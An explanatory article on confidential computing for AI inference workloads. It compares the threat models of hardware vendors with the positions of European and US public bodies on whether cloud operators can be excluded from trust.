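# Threat models and trust assumptions of confidential computing for AI workloads

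## What confidential computing is and whom it is meant to keep out

Confidential computing is a way of running a program on somebody else's machine so that the people and software in charge of the machine cannot read or alter the program's data while it runs. The usual definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. It requires the computation to run in an area isolated by the hardware, and the hardware must be able to prove this to an outsider.

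Confidential computing addresses a gap in ordinary encryption. Companies routinely encrypt data at rest on a disk and data in transit across a network. An ordinary program, however, has to decrypt numbers before it can add or compare them, so data in use, inside the processor and its memory, stays unencrypted for as long as the program needs it. On a rented server, the cloud company's own software controls that memory. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI states in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines (simulated computers, many of which share one server) without any restriction.

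A language model produces an answer by multiplying the user's input with its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The largest systems have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The arithmetic needs direct access to the input, the weights and the output, as *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains. On an unprotected server, the prompt, the generated text, the weights and the KV cache (the model's intermediate results for the conversation so far) are all in plaintext, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

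The secrets in an AI workload belong to different parties. The model owner wants the weights and architecture kept private. The data owner, who may be a single user or a hospital, wants the same for prompts and answers. The operator runs the server and often wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see their secrets.

### The building blocks

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a machine whose memory and execution are isolated by hardware from the rest of the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium argues for using hardware on the grounds that any layer of software depends on the layers beneath it, so whoever controls a lower layer can get around protections in a higher one. The host is everything on the machine outside the TEE, including the operating system, the boot firmware and the hypervisor, which is the software that creates virtual machines and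 divides the hardware among them.

Some TEEs, called enclaves, hold a single process or part of one. Intel's SGX is the best-known design. An enclave can contain very little code, which makes it easier to review, but developers have to split their applications to fit. Other TEEs, called confidential virtual machines (confidential VMs), hold a complete virtual machine with its own operating system, so existing applications run in them unchanged. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA all work this way. NVIDIA's protection for AI workloads on its graphics processors (GPUs) works only in combination with a confidential VM.

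Main memory sits on chips outside the processor, so a TEE needs to encrypt it. An engine in the memory controller decrypts data entering the processor and encrypts data leaving it, so the program works on plaintext inside the chip. Each confidential VM has its own temporary key, which the hardware withholds from the hypervisor and all other software.

Measurement and remote attestation let a remote customer check that the isolated area exists and what is running in it, which isolation alone does not. When the host loads a program into a TEE, the hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash that changes if anything in the code or settings changes. The processor puts the measurement in a report along with its own model and firmware version, and signs the report with a key held in hardware. The customer checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the measurement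 matches the software it expected.

The program is not secret, because the host copies it into memory unencrypted. A key-release service therefore has to supply passwords and decryption keys later, and it releases them only to a TEE whose attestation report meets a policy written in advance.

### What to protect, and from whom

Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data. Integrity means that they cannot change the data or the code without being detected. Freshness means that data read back is the latest version written, not an older version that was once valid. Availability means that the service keeps running.

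Encryption alone provides only the first of these. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) illustrates the gaps with the link between processor and GPU. An attacker who alters an encrypted message is unlikely to produce a chosen result, but can easily cause errors that nobody notices. NVIDIA's cipher, AES-GCM, therefore attaches an authentication tag to each message, and the tag no longer matches if anyone changes the contents. An attacker can also record a genuine message and resend it later with its tag still valid. To prevent this, both ends keep a running count and use it to encrypt each message, so an old message fails to decrypt if it is resent. Availability has no comparable remedy, because whoever controls the power supply can turn the server off.

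A threat model states what a system should withstand, and it has to name a property as well as an adversary. "Safe from the administrator" is ambiguous, for example, because an administrator who cannot read a confidential VM can still delete it. The Confidential Computing Consortium leaves availability out of scope and calls integrity, rollback and replay grey areas that vendors treat differently. Even for confidentiality, its stated goal is only to make an attack by the machine's owner no longer "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may judge that viability differently.

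ANSSI sorts adversaries into four classes that roughly increase in power. The weakest is the co-tenant, another customer whose virtual machine (VM) runs on the same server. A co-tenant has legitimate access only to its own resources, so it needs a flaw in the isolation or a side channel (an observable effect, such as timing, that reveals secrets) to learn about its neighbours. Ordinary VMs are already designed to prevent this. ANSSI considers them adequate for the purpose and recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer.

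The next adversary is the privileged administrator, or an intruder who has gained the same powers by taking over the hypervisor. This adversary can start and stop workloads, tamper with them before they start, and, on a normal server, read and write their memory. Confidential computing exists mainly to protect against this adversary, and ANSSI knows of no other hardware-based protection on the market that does so.

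Some administrators, however, work inside the boundary. Many organisations use software called Kubernetes to manage their programs across servers. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command session inside a confidential VM and read sensitive data there. Memory encryption does not prevent this. Their remedy is to release keys to the attested application instead of the whole VM, and to disable the guest system's memory-dumping functions.

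Someone with physical access to the server is a more powerful attacker than the administrator, able to read memory chips directly and tap or alter the traffic between components. Sources differ on how far the technology is supposed to resist such a person. The Consortium counts removing memory chips while they still hold data, watching a bus and plugging in a hostile device as basic attacks that are in scope, but excludes long, invasive work on the processor itself. According to ANSSI, hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets entirely.

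The most powerful attacker is the manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain, who could copy the private keys stored in the hardware. ANSSI also puts anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier in this class. Attestation does not protect against these attackers, because the customer verifies it by checking the manufacturer's signature.

"The operator" of a cloud service can mean its administrators or the technicians who can open the server racks, and these are different adversaries. A claim that customers need not trust the operator is much stronger if it also covers the technicians.

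### One request, from the user's device to the GPU and back

Suppose a user asks a question to a chatbot running in a confidential VM with an NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for the confidential mode on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPU platforms.

Before the user types anything, the VM has to verify the GPU and obtain the model. When the VM boots, NVIDIA's driver inside it establishes session keys with a small control processor on the GPU. The VM then sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number, so an old report can't be reused. The VM compares the measurements in the report with reference values from NVIDIA. Programs can run on the GPU only after these checks succeed. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch, the model's weights are stored encrypted in a bucket, and the VM needs a decryption key to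 use them. To get it, the VM sends a key-release service its own attestation report, which contains a newly made public key. The service checks the report and encrypts the decryption key so that only this VM can recover it.

The user's device encrypts a prompt before sending it, and conventional and confidential services differ in where they decrypt it. A conventional service decrypts the prompt as it enters the provider's network, then forwards it to the model. In a confidential service, the device encrypts the prompt to a key that only an attested TEE can use. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (Russinovich, 2024) describes such a service, in which the systems for load balancing, authentication and billing handle the prompt without being able to read it. Software inside the confidential VM then decrypts the prompt and tokenizes it, cutting the text into numbered fragments that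 the model can take as input.

The tokens still have to reach the GPU, but the processor does not let the GPU read the VM's private memory. The VM therefore encrypts the tokens with a session key and places them in a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks its authentication tag and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, where the model runs. The GPU then encrypts the output tokens and places them in the bounce buffer. The VM decrypts them, turns them back into text and encrypts that text for the user's device.

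| Where the data is | What the operator can read without protection | What the operator can read with it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's front-end services | The prompt | Ciphertext |
| Main memory of the VM | Prompt, tokens, KV cache, weights | Ciphertext |
| Link between processor and GPU | Tokens, weights, commands | Ciphertext, some command metadata, the timing of transfers |
| GPU memory and control registers | Device memory and registers | A small number of registers |
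| Return path to the user | The answer | Ciphertext |

The entries for the GPU rest largely on *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), who tested an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. With the confidential mode off, an administrator on the host can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. The researchers read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the GPU's register space from the host. With the confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 still returned a value. NVIDIA has not published what most registers do, so nobody outside the company can say whether those 1,042 are harmless.

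They also found that most of the queue data surrounding commands to the GPU's control processor was unencrypted, although the contents of the commands were encrypted. A hostile host could follow the progress of commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them by changing queue positions. Larger memory transfers over this control channel also took measurably longer, which reveals something about their size. None of this reveals a prompt, but it makes the claim that "the operator sees only ciphertext" slightly too strong.

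Data inside the GPU has to be in plaintext while the model runs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its NVLink connections to other GPUs, and that the Blackwell generation encrypts both. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, a firewall in the GPU keeps the host's software out of that memory. The main defence against someone with a probe is that the memory is in the same dense package as the processor, and opening the package may well destroy it.

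This encryption slows workloads, but published measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% on well-configured Blackwell B200 GPUs. They assumed the security guarantee held and did not test it. Schambach and colleagues ran a small Llama model on a Hopper-generation H200 and found an overhead of 62.8%, which fell to 35.0% as they processed more requests at once. Different hardware and software probably explain part of the gap. Asad and Grunseid attribute slowdowns of 30 to 40% in their own tests mostly to avoidable settings, such as serving software that issues GPU operations one at a time, each with its own encrypted command.

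### What remains trusted, and three views of the result

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the security guarantee. Calling a component "trusted" means that the guarantee depends on it, not that it is trustworthy. On a conventional cloud server, the TCB includes the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor. Confidential computing aims to remove these from the TCB. The TCB still includes the processor, the GPU, the firmware their manufacturers sign, and every program inside the confidential VM. For example, an inference server that writes prompts to an unprotected log will leak them no matter how secure the hardware is.

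People who agree on this description still disagree about how much confidential computing reduces the need to trust the cloud operator. The most confident view is that the operator no longer needs to be trusted with secrets at all. Companies already sell services on that basis. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, for example, promises that prompt and response stay protected across both processor and GPU for the whole request. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* more cautiously says that people with privileged access to the infrastructure should not be able to see weights, keys or decrypted memory "through normal platform control", and that the operator is still trusted for availability.

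ANSSI considers hardware isolation useful only as an added layer. It believes the technology makes attacks harder but cannot protect data from a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. It says customers who fear such an attack should move to a provider they trust or to their own machines.

A third view is that cryptography should replace trust in hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, so the server holds no plaintext that an administrator or chip manufacturer could steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. The Consortium adds that homomorphic encryption alone does not show that the server performed the right computation, so users would still need another reason to trust the result.

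## The case that the cloud operator need not be trusted

The customer of an ordinary cloud server has to trust many parties, and the companies behind confidential computing argue that their technology reduces these to a few. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, the customer can stop trusting the vendors of the host's operating system and device drivers, the makers of the platform and its peripherals, and the service provider and its administrators. The customer must still trust the makers of the processor and GPU and the developers of the software inside the TEE, but can choose and check that software.

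This exchange is useful even to a customer who thinks the provider is honest. In its white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) gives two reasons for isolating virtual machines from the hypervisor. One is to keep data confidential from the cloud administrator, and the other is to limit the customer's exposure to bugs in the provider's infrastructure. An intruder who exploits such a bug gains the hypervisor's powers even if the provider is honest.

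The provider still starts the VM, and AMD acknowledges in a presentation on attestation that the provider may launch the VM incorrectly or misconfigure the platform. But the VM holds no secrets at that stage, because the customer sends keys only after attestation. NVIDIA describes the result as a system in which checking evidence and releasing keys "replace direct platform trust".

Critics object that this concentrates trust in one or two manufacturers. Proponents answer that a manufacturer is easier to examine than a provider's staff. It sells the same design to everyone, so one evaluation can serve all its customers, whereas no comparable audit could cover the future conduct of every administrator in a data centre. The Consortium lists several methods of evaluation, including assessment by independent laboratories, audits of open-source components and formal certification. Intel, for example,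 publishes the source code of the central TDX firmware module.

Buying the right hardware is not enough to remove the need to trust the cloud operator. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes three levels of adoption. At level 1, a company moves its workloads into confidential VMs and changes nothing else. The hardware keeps the hypervisor out, but nobody verifies that this protection is on, and the workload receives its data even if it is off. The Consortium does not count this as confidential computing.

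At level 2, a key-release service requires an attestation report before it releases keys. The report covers the VM's image but not the applications loaded into it later, and anyone who can log in to the VM can change what runs there. Level 3 adds a measurement of the application itself and removes interactive logins, which also shuts out most of the customer's own administrators. The Consortium regards level 3 as the baseline, although this level requires a purpose-built VM and restricts the logs engineers normally use to fix faults.

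### How a hypervisor can manage memory that it cannot read

A hypervisor has to allocate and reclaim memory and decide when each VM runs. The case that the operator need not be trusted therefore depends on letting the hypervisor do these jobs while preventing it from abusing the control they give it.

AMD took three generations to protect VMs against a hostile hypervisor. SEV, introduced in 2016, encrypted each VM's memory, and SEV-ES added encryption of the processor's registers in 2017. Both assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that might contain bugs but was not trying to attack its guests. Encryption alone cannot stop a hostile hypervisor, which may still be able to overwrite a page it cannot read with junk, restore an earlier copy of the ciphertext, or swap one page for another.

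To prevent this, SEV-SNP requires that when a VM reads one of its private pages, it get either the value it last wrote there or an error. The hardware enforces most of this rule with a Reverse Map Table, which has one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory available to VMs. The entry records who owns the page and, if a VM owns it, the address where it belongs in that VM's memory. The processor checks the table before any write, and before a VM reads its private memory. If a hypervisor tries to overwrite a VM's page, the write fails the check, so the hypervisor cannot corrupt the page or restore an old copy. It also cannot make two of the VM's addresses point to the same physical page, because each entry holds only one address.

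The hypervisor's one remaining trick is to assign a second physical page to an address that the VM already uses, so that part of the VM's data seems to disappear. To prevent this, the hardware marks every newly assigned page as unvalidated, and only the VM can validate it with a special instruction. Software in the VM tracks what it has validated, so it can refuse the substitute.

Intel TDX relies more on firmware. Intel's white paper on TDX describes a processor mode in which only a module signed by Intel can run. The hypervisor has to call this module to create a confidential VM or add memory to it. The module keeps its own record of page ownership and encrypts the tables that translate the VM's private addresses. When a VM pauses, the module saves the VM's registers to protected memory and clears them before the hypervisor regains control. If the hypervisor tries to read the VM's private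 memory, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext.

Both designs rely mainly on access control for isolation. *Hardware-Supported Cryptographic Protection of Random Access Memory* (Avanzi, Mihalcea et al., 2022) describes confidential computing generally in the same way, with access rules protecting the VM from privileged software and some architectures adding cryptography to protect it from physical attacks. This explains much of what vendors promise and what they leave out, because the processor can check every request that software makes but not what someone does to a memory module with a probe.

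### A claim about cost

The Consortium aims to make an attack by the machine's owner no longer economically or logically viable. This is weaker than promising to make one impossible, and the Consortium acknowledges that there is no "absolute security". AMD asks readers to treat every description in its white paper as a goal that the finished products may not meet, and Intel also notes that no product can be absolutely secure.

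The economic part of the Consortium's aim depends on whether an attack is worth its cost. It is if *p* × *V* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the data's value to the attacker and *C* is the cost of the attack. Confidential computing lowers *p* and raises *C*, but it does not change *V*. One person's chat history may be worth very little to a cloud employee who would have to risk prison to get it. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the weights of a leading model represent billions of dollars of research and development. The same server could therefore meet the aim for the chat history and miss it for the weights.

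Attacks also become easier over time. The Consortium counts attacks on the cryptography as in scope and recommends designs that allow ciphers to be replaced when somebody breaks them or quantum computers make them obsolete, but it says that ciphers built into hardware are generally impractical to replace. A customer who needs a secret kept for decades is relying on an estimate of how difficult attacks will be long after the chip was designed.

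### What the vendors include and exclude

The table below compares the vendors' threat models. "In" means the vendor aims to protect against the threat, and "out" means it makes no such promise. The Arm column relies mainly on a comparison by Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues in *Confidential Computing*. Its entry on boot firmware comes from *Threat Analysis components*, the threat model of TF-RMM, an open-source project that develops the firmware for managing Arm's confidential VMs.

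| Threat | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA | NVIDIA GPU with a confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | In | In: "fully untrusted" | In | In |
| Boot firmware | In | In | Partly: the most privileged firmware stays trusted | Not named, but privileged host access is in |
| Co-tenant | In | In | Not stated | Not stated |
| Malicious device | In | In | In, for devices that access memory directly | Not stated |
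| Passive physical attack | Partly: "a limited set of techniques" | Partly: removed memory chips in, live memory bus out | Depends on the chip | Out |
| Active physical attack | Partly: some tampering in, replay out | Out | Protection against corruption and replay depends on the chip | Out |
| Side channels | Out, according to Bertani and colleagues | Mostly out: optional protection for branch prediction | Out | Out |
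| Denial of service against the VM | Out: "not a security objective" | Out | Out | Out: the operator "stays trusted for availability" |
| Supply chain | Not stated | Not stated: AMD's own hardware is "fully trusted" | Not stated | Not stated |

The upper rows support the proponents' case. Intel and AMD both treat the hypervisor and boot firmware as hostile, and AMD assumes that all the untrusted components may work together in an attack. In the lower rows, the vendors promise different protections or none. Arm licenses its designs to other chip makers, which is probably why so much in its column depends on the particular chip.

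Even specialists disagree about what vendors promise. Bertani and colleagues list Intel's position on replay as unspecified, although Intel's white paper covers replay by software but excludes replay by physical attack. They also appear to mark AMD as unprotected against the theft of memory chips, an attack AMD says its encryption can block. Their entries for Arm therefore deserve some caution.

NVIDIA also does not promise protection against several threats that the table omits: a malicious VM image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs prompts, and a compromised administrator of the key-release service. Hardware isolation cannot help with these because they are all failures inside the trusted part of the system.

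### Why physical replay is excluded

In its stronger integrity mode, Intel TDX stores a 28-bit authentication tag for each cache line, the small block of memory a processor reads at once. An attacker who alters a line without the key has about a 1 in 268 million chance of matching the tag, and one failed check terminates the VM. But a tag alone does not stop replay, in which an attacker with a device on the memory bus records a line with its tag and puts both back later.

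The standard defence against replay is to give each line of memory a version number, so that the processor can detect an old copy. These numbers take up too much space to keep on the chip, but if they are stored in ordinary memory, the attacker can replay them too. Designers therefore protect them with a tree of checks, in which each level is used to verify the one below and only the top level stays inside the processor.

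The tree grows with the memory. One tebibyte contains about 17 billion cache lines of 64 bytes. If each node of the tree covers eight nodes below it, twelve levels separate a line from the top, and verifying a single read may require several more. Caching parts of the tree reduces the delay but does not remove it. Chip makers dropped this protection from recent server products to support larger memories, and Intel's current version of SGX for servers no longer guarantees freshness. AI workloads need large, fast memory, which is where the tree's overhead is greatest.

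In 2020, AMD gave a different reason for excluding attacks on a live memory bus, saying that they are very complex and require "a significant level of local access and resources". This is another estimate of what an attack requires, and it is now less convincing because researchers have since carried out such attacks on current servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope.

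Vendors rely on the data centre's physical security to prevent the physical attacks that confidential computing does not stop. The Consortium wrote in 2022 that monitoring a memory bus was within the scope of its threat model. But in a 2026 paper it wrote that confidential computing does not protect against all physical attacks, and that protection also depends on the data centre's physical security. Intel similarly advises customers to understand how the platforms they rely on are physically protected.

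Intel has begun to let customers check who is responsible for a machine's physical security. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud provider. A customer could then refuse to release keys to a machine whose owner is unknown. This is a sensible precaution, but it brings back some of the trust that the technology was supposed to remove. Although the customer no longer has to trust the provider's administrators with its data, it must still trust the provider to control who can open the rack.

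### Availability, side channels and the supply chain

All four vendors exclude denial of service against the VM from their threat models, and better chip design would not change this. Intel notes in its Linux guidance that the hypervisor controls all the resources a confidential VM uses, so it can always withhold them. NVIDIA adds that the operator can block the network or refuse to launch the VM.

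The provider also has a legitimate need to be able to stop a VM. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can regain control of the processor and terminate any VM, and the VM cannot prevent this. Without that guarantee, one customer's VM could take over a shared machine and lock everyone else out. Promising each VM a minimum running time would conflict with AMD's guarantee.

Proponents can accept this exclusion because an outage is much easier to deal with than a theft. A customer notices when its service stops, and it can keep a second copy with another provider. The theft of model weights may leave no trace, and nobody can recall the weights afterward. The design also sometimes turns a worse failure into an outage. When TDX detects tampering with a VM's memory, it stops the VM instead of letting it run on corrupted data.

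Side channels are a more damaging omission. The Consortium says that the confidentiality of a TEE rests on the assumption that no exploitable side channels exist. It divides responsibility for preventing them among chip makers, other vendors and application developers. AMD likewise expects programmers to write sensitive code, such as cryptographic libraries, so that it does not leak data through them.

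AMD also leaves out fingerprinting, in which an observer works out which program a VM is running from its memory accesses or performance counters. It argues that the data is usually more sensitive than the code, so it matters little if somebody learns which version of a database a company uses. That argument is weaker for AI, because a model's owner may want to keep the architecture secret.

The vendors' documents contain little about the supply chain, so the Consortium's position is the clearest guide. Its threat model includes crude changes made before delivery, such as an added debugging port, but excludes attacks during the processor's manufacture and attacks on the process that puts secret keys into it.

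### Why people who protect AI models want it

AI companies have a particular reason to accept these limits, because they cannot run a model without decrypting its weights. Gekker and colleagues argue that conventional perimeter security leaves the decrypted weights exposed to insiders and to anyone who has already broken in. They note that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI chips, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models.

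Their agenda is the most systematic attempt so far to rank the technology against other ways of securing AI. They come from the security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and several other organisations. They interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society scored the candidate priorities. Seven other experts judged how hard each priority would be to implement.

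Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft of AI assets, better sharing of information about incidents, and rules for what AI agents may do. It did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness. That score depends on the effort required and how much others are already doing, so the result may partly reflect work under way at Microsoft and OpenAI and at Amazon and Anthropic. Only 14 people gave scores, so small differences in rank mean little.

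The authors also disclose commercial interests. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits. Under its former name, Pattern Labs, the company co-wrote the confidential inference design with Anthropic. The declared conflicts mostly concern recommendations on testing, auditing and standards, and RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers who knew about the conflicts.

Gekker and colleagues attach conditions to their support. They want data protected throughout its life, from the encrypted prompt to the encrypted answer, and equivalent protection when developers fine-tune a model. They describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, citing the lack of common attestation standards and the difficulty of managing keys at scale. They also note that most current work covers inference, while training handles equally sensitive data and unfinished versions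 of the model.

One use they propose is an especially hard test of the case for confidential computing. A company could run its secret model on a customer's premises, on hardware the company does not own, while keeping control of the weights. A large cloud provider's guards and locked racks help protect against the physical attacks that vendors exclude from their threat models, but on the customer's premises, the party that might want to copy the weights also controls physical access to the hardware. The same experts separately ranked the development of a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth in importance.

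## The case that hardware isolation is only an added layer

In its position paper, ANSSI disagrees with the most confident vendors about how much a customer should rely on confidential computing. Its answer depends on which attacker the customer wants to protect against.

### ANSSI's verdict on each attacker

A customer that fears only other tenants on the server needs little beyond an ordinary VM. If it adds a confidential VM and trusts the host, it does not need remote attestation, because it can check the system logs to see whether the VM is in confidential mode.

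ANSSI counts the protection of a VM's memory as a real gain against the administrator, but on two conditions. First, the customer must attest everything in the TCB, because a tampered program can leak data even inside a TEE, and so can a genuine program that the host runs outside one. Second, the customer must harden the VM against the host. Ordinary operating systems are designed for trustworthy hardware, but in a confidential VM the hypervisor supplies the virtual devices and can inject interrupts (signals that make the processor pause its current work), any of which may be malicious.

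ANSSI still does not think confidential computing can withstand a targeted, active attack by an administrator. Such an attacker feeds the VM false inputs or manipulates its execution instead of only trying to read its memory. According to ANSSI, the technology has too many known vulnerabilities to protect against this effectively.

A physical attacker may be able to extract the keys that a processor uses to sign its attestation reports. Anyone who holds those keys can forge a report for a TEE that does not exist, so ANSSI warns that hardware attacks can void everything attestation guarantees. It also tells customers with highly sensitive data to consider whether they trust the whole supply chain.

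In its examples, ANSSI lists a rogue employee as a malicious administrator but a malicious cloud provider as a physical attacker, because the provider can open any rack. This puts the provider among the attackers whom vendors exclude from their threat models.

### Why ANSSI does not trust the technology further

Proponents list formal certification among the ways to examine a manufacturer's design. ANSSI, which itself certifies security products, points out that as of October 2025 none of the server TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm had been evaluated under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. ANSSI has certified several other TEEs under the scheme, but none of them could run code securely for a remote customer. Evaluations often use a "protection profile", a standard set of requirements for one type of product, and at that time no profile covered that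 ability. Customers had to rely on the vendors' documentation and on researchers looking for flaws.

Standards bodies have since begun to fill part of this gap. The German standards institute DIN lists a draft international standard on confidential computing (*Cybersecurity*, 2026). The draft covers only an overview and concepts, so it is unlikely to give a laboratory much to test a product against.

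ANSSI also says that attackers have regularly circumvented these protections in the ten years since they appeared, using methods such as malicious interrupts and the theft of signing keys. More recently, SC Magazine UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported research in which an attacker silently redirected a customer's connection to a compromised machine.

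This record is weaker evidence than it may seem, because researchers find flaws in ordinary hypervisors too, and a design that nobody had attacked would have a cleaner record without being any safer. But ANSSI concludes only that customers should expect further failures and plan for them, for example by checking the firmware version in the attestation report, and that providers should be ready to install fixes quickly.

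A more immediate problem is that customers of public clouds cannot meet ANSSI's first condition. Providers usually supply some of the code inside the VM, such as the firmware that starts it, and ANSSI found no cloud where a customer could attest the full chain of startup code in a confidential VM. Any gap in that chain could let a rogue administrator insert altered code. Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* that confidential VMs fall short in public clouds.

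Most customers rent the provider's databases, login systems and monitoring tools as well as VMs that they control. ANSSI says that once these services process a customer's data, the TCB is effectively the provider's entire environment and most of the benefit of confidential computing disappears. It adds in passing that provider-run "confidential services" deserve as much caution as the ordinary versions.

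Key management is a common example. If the provider runs the key-release service, the customer has to trust the provider not to misuse the keys. "Bring your own key" schemes do not solve this, because the customer creates the key but hands it to the provider. An independent key-release service solves it but reduces availability, because an outage at the cloud, at the key service or on the link between them can stop the whole system.

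### What ANSSI tells customers and providers to do

For most workloads, ANSSI recommends confidential VMs even without attestation or hardening. The protection is then limited, but it still makes some attacks harder, such as reading memory with administrator privileges.

ANSSI asks much more of customers who expect active attacks from the host. They must attest the hardware, their own software and any code the provider adds, release secrets only after those checks succeed, and install defences against the latest known attacks. This requires expert knowledge, and some of the defences slow the system down. Customers can also lose useful functions, such as remote administration, if they remove the provider's privileged software from the VM.

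ANSSI thinks customers who move to dedicated machines because they fear the provider should still use confidential computing there. A customer with its own machine can choose the firmware and attest the whole startup chain, which it cannot do on a public cloud. The hardware then offers some protection against malware that has gained high privileges and against attempts to recover data from memory chips after a shutdown.

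ANSSI wants providers to make the same checks possible on rented machines. It says they should offer open-source firmware for the VM, measure every stage of startup up to the customer's own files, and let customers either modify these components or rebuild them from source to confirm that they match. These changes would remove one of ANSSI's main objections, but they would not help against someone who can physically open the server.

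### How far other public bodies agree

Germany's data protection authorities had reached a similar position a few months earlier. In DSK's *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), a resolution by their joint conference, they criticise advertising that promises to keep data secret even from the cloud operator. They say the underlying technologies were originally meant mainly to separate customers who share hardware. Keeping data from the operator requires a "completely different and much stronger" attacker model (in translation), because the operator has physical access and many ways to manipulate the hardware and software.

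DSK considers data secret from the operator as an organisation only if the data is always encrypted with a key that the operator can neither learn nor use. The operator must also prove that it never has an opportunity to interfere with the encryption, for example by replacing a customer's key with its own. DSK still recommends confidential computing as a further layer of defence that typically gives valuable protection against other customers and individual insiders, but says customers should generally assume the operator has ways to reach the data.

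ANSSI and DSK differ mainly in emphasis. ANSSI gives engineering advice and tells some customers to choose another option. DSK is concerned with accountability, so it asks organisations to check the provider's claims against a specific attacker model and document their conclusions.

Switzerland's federal cybersecurity office, BACS, initially took a much more favourable view. Its technology brief *Confidential computing* (2025) stated that the provider cannot access the data or tamper with the code as long as the hardware works as intended. BACS described many side-channel attacks as still theoretical and recommended the technology for security-critical applications wherever feasible and affordable. It acknowledged that a provider could conspire with a chip maker, but considered this extremely difficult and even harder to keep secret. That argument leaves out a provider that can attack the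 hardware in its own data centre without the chip maker's help.

BACS was more cautious a year later. *Anforderungen und Empfehlungen für eine sichere verteilte Verarbeitung schützenswerter Informationen* (2026), its brief on processing sensitive information, warns against blind trust in manufacturers' promises and notes that attackers have already broken the technology in some circumstances, especially with physical access. The office now prefers that organisations process such information in their own secured data centres. Unlike ANSSI, however, BACS still allows an organisation to use an operator it does not trust if it trusts the hardware maker and checks that the technology is adequate for the particular case.

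In April 2026 Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, added confidential computing to C5, its catalogue of security criteria for cloud providers. According to KolTEQ's *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026), a consultancy's summary, the new criteria call for technical safeguards that prevent the provider from accessing customers' data and keys. They also grade attestation from "weak", where the provider manages it, to "very strong", where the customer verifies it in a fully trusted environment. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue* reports that the new catalogue applies to audits starting on or after 1 June 2027. An audit can confirm that a provider has put safeguards in place, but not that they would survive an attack by the provider.

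A draft from NIST, the United States' standards agency, is closer to the vendors' view. In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), one of whom (Knoll) works for Intel, show how to run an encrypted AI model on sample health data in "potentially untrusted cloud environments". They write that confidential computing can make data opaque to the cloud provider, but their more detailed claims are narrower, and ANSSI could accept most of them. They expect confidential computing to significantly reduce the risk from privileged infrastructure software when the platform is patched and the customer has verified its configuration.

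### A compromised operator and a hostile one

Proponents can accept most of ANSSI's facts and still argue that the technology stops the attackers that customers are most likely to face. A curious employee with the right privileges can copy an ordinary VM's memory with standard tools. To get the same data from a confidential VM, the employee would need to find an exploitable flaw or get into the server room with special equipment. An outsider who has broken into the hypervisor faces the same obstacle. Most of these attackers are probably opportunists who will look for an easier target.

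ANSSI agrees that the technology hinders these attackers. The claim that they are the most common is hard to test, because cloud companies have little reason to publicise abuse by their own staff. Even if it is true, a customer with one very valuable secret, such as the weights of a leading AI model, may care more about a single determined attacker than about many opportunists.

The two sides disagree about whether the operator itself may be the adversary. A compromised operator is an honest company whose systems an intruder or rogue employee is using against its customers. A hostile operator attacks its customers itself, by choice or under compulsion.

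Some threat models count malicious insiders and outside attackers as the operator, but not the company itself. *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, defines the "system operator" adversary as a malicious insider at the cloud provider or an attacker with privileged access to its infrastructure. A system that withstands this adversary might still fail against the company that employs the insider.

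| | Compromised operator | Hostile operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | An intruder or rogue employee, against the company's wishes | The company, by choice or under compulsion |
| Data centre guards and access records | Obstruct the attacker | Are under the attacker's control |
| Provider's key service and VM firmware | The attacker has to subvert them | The attacker already controls them |
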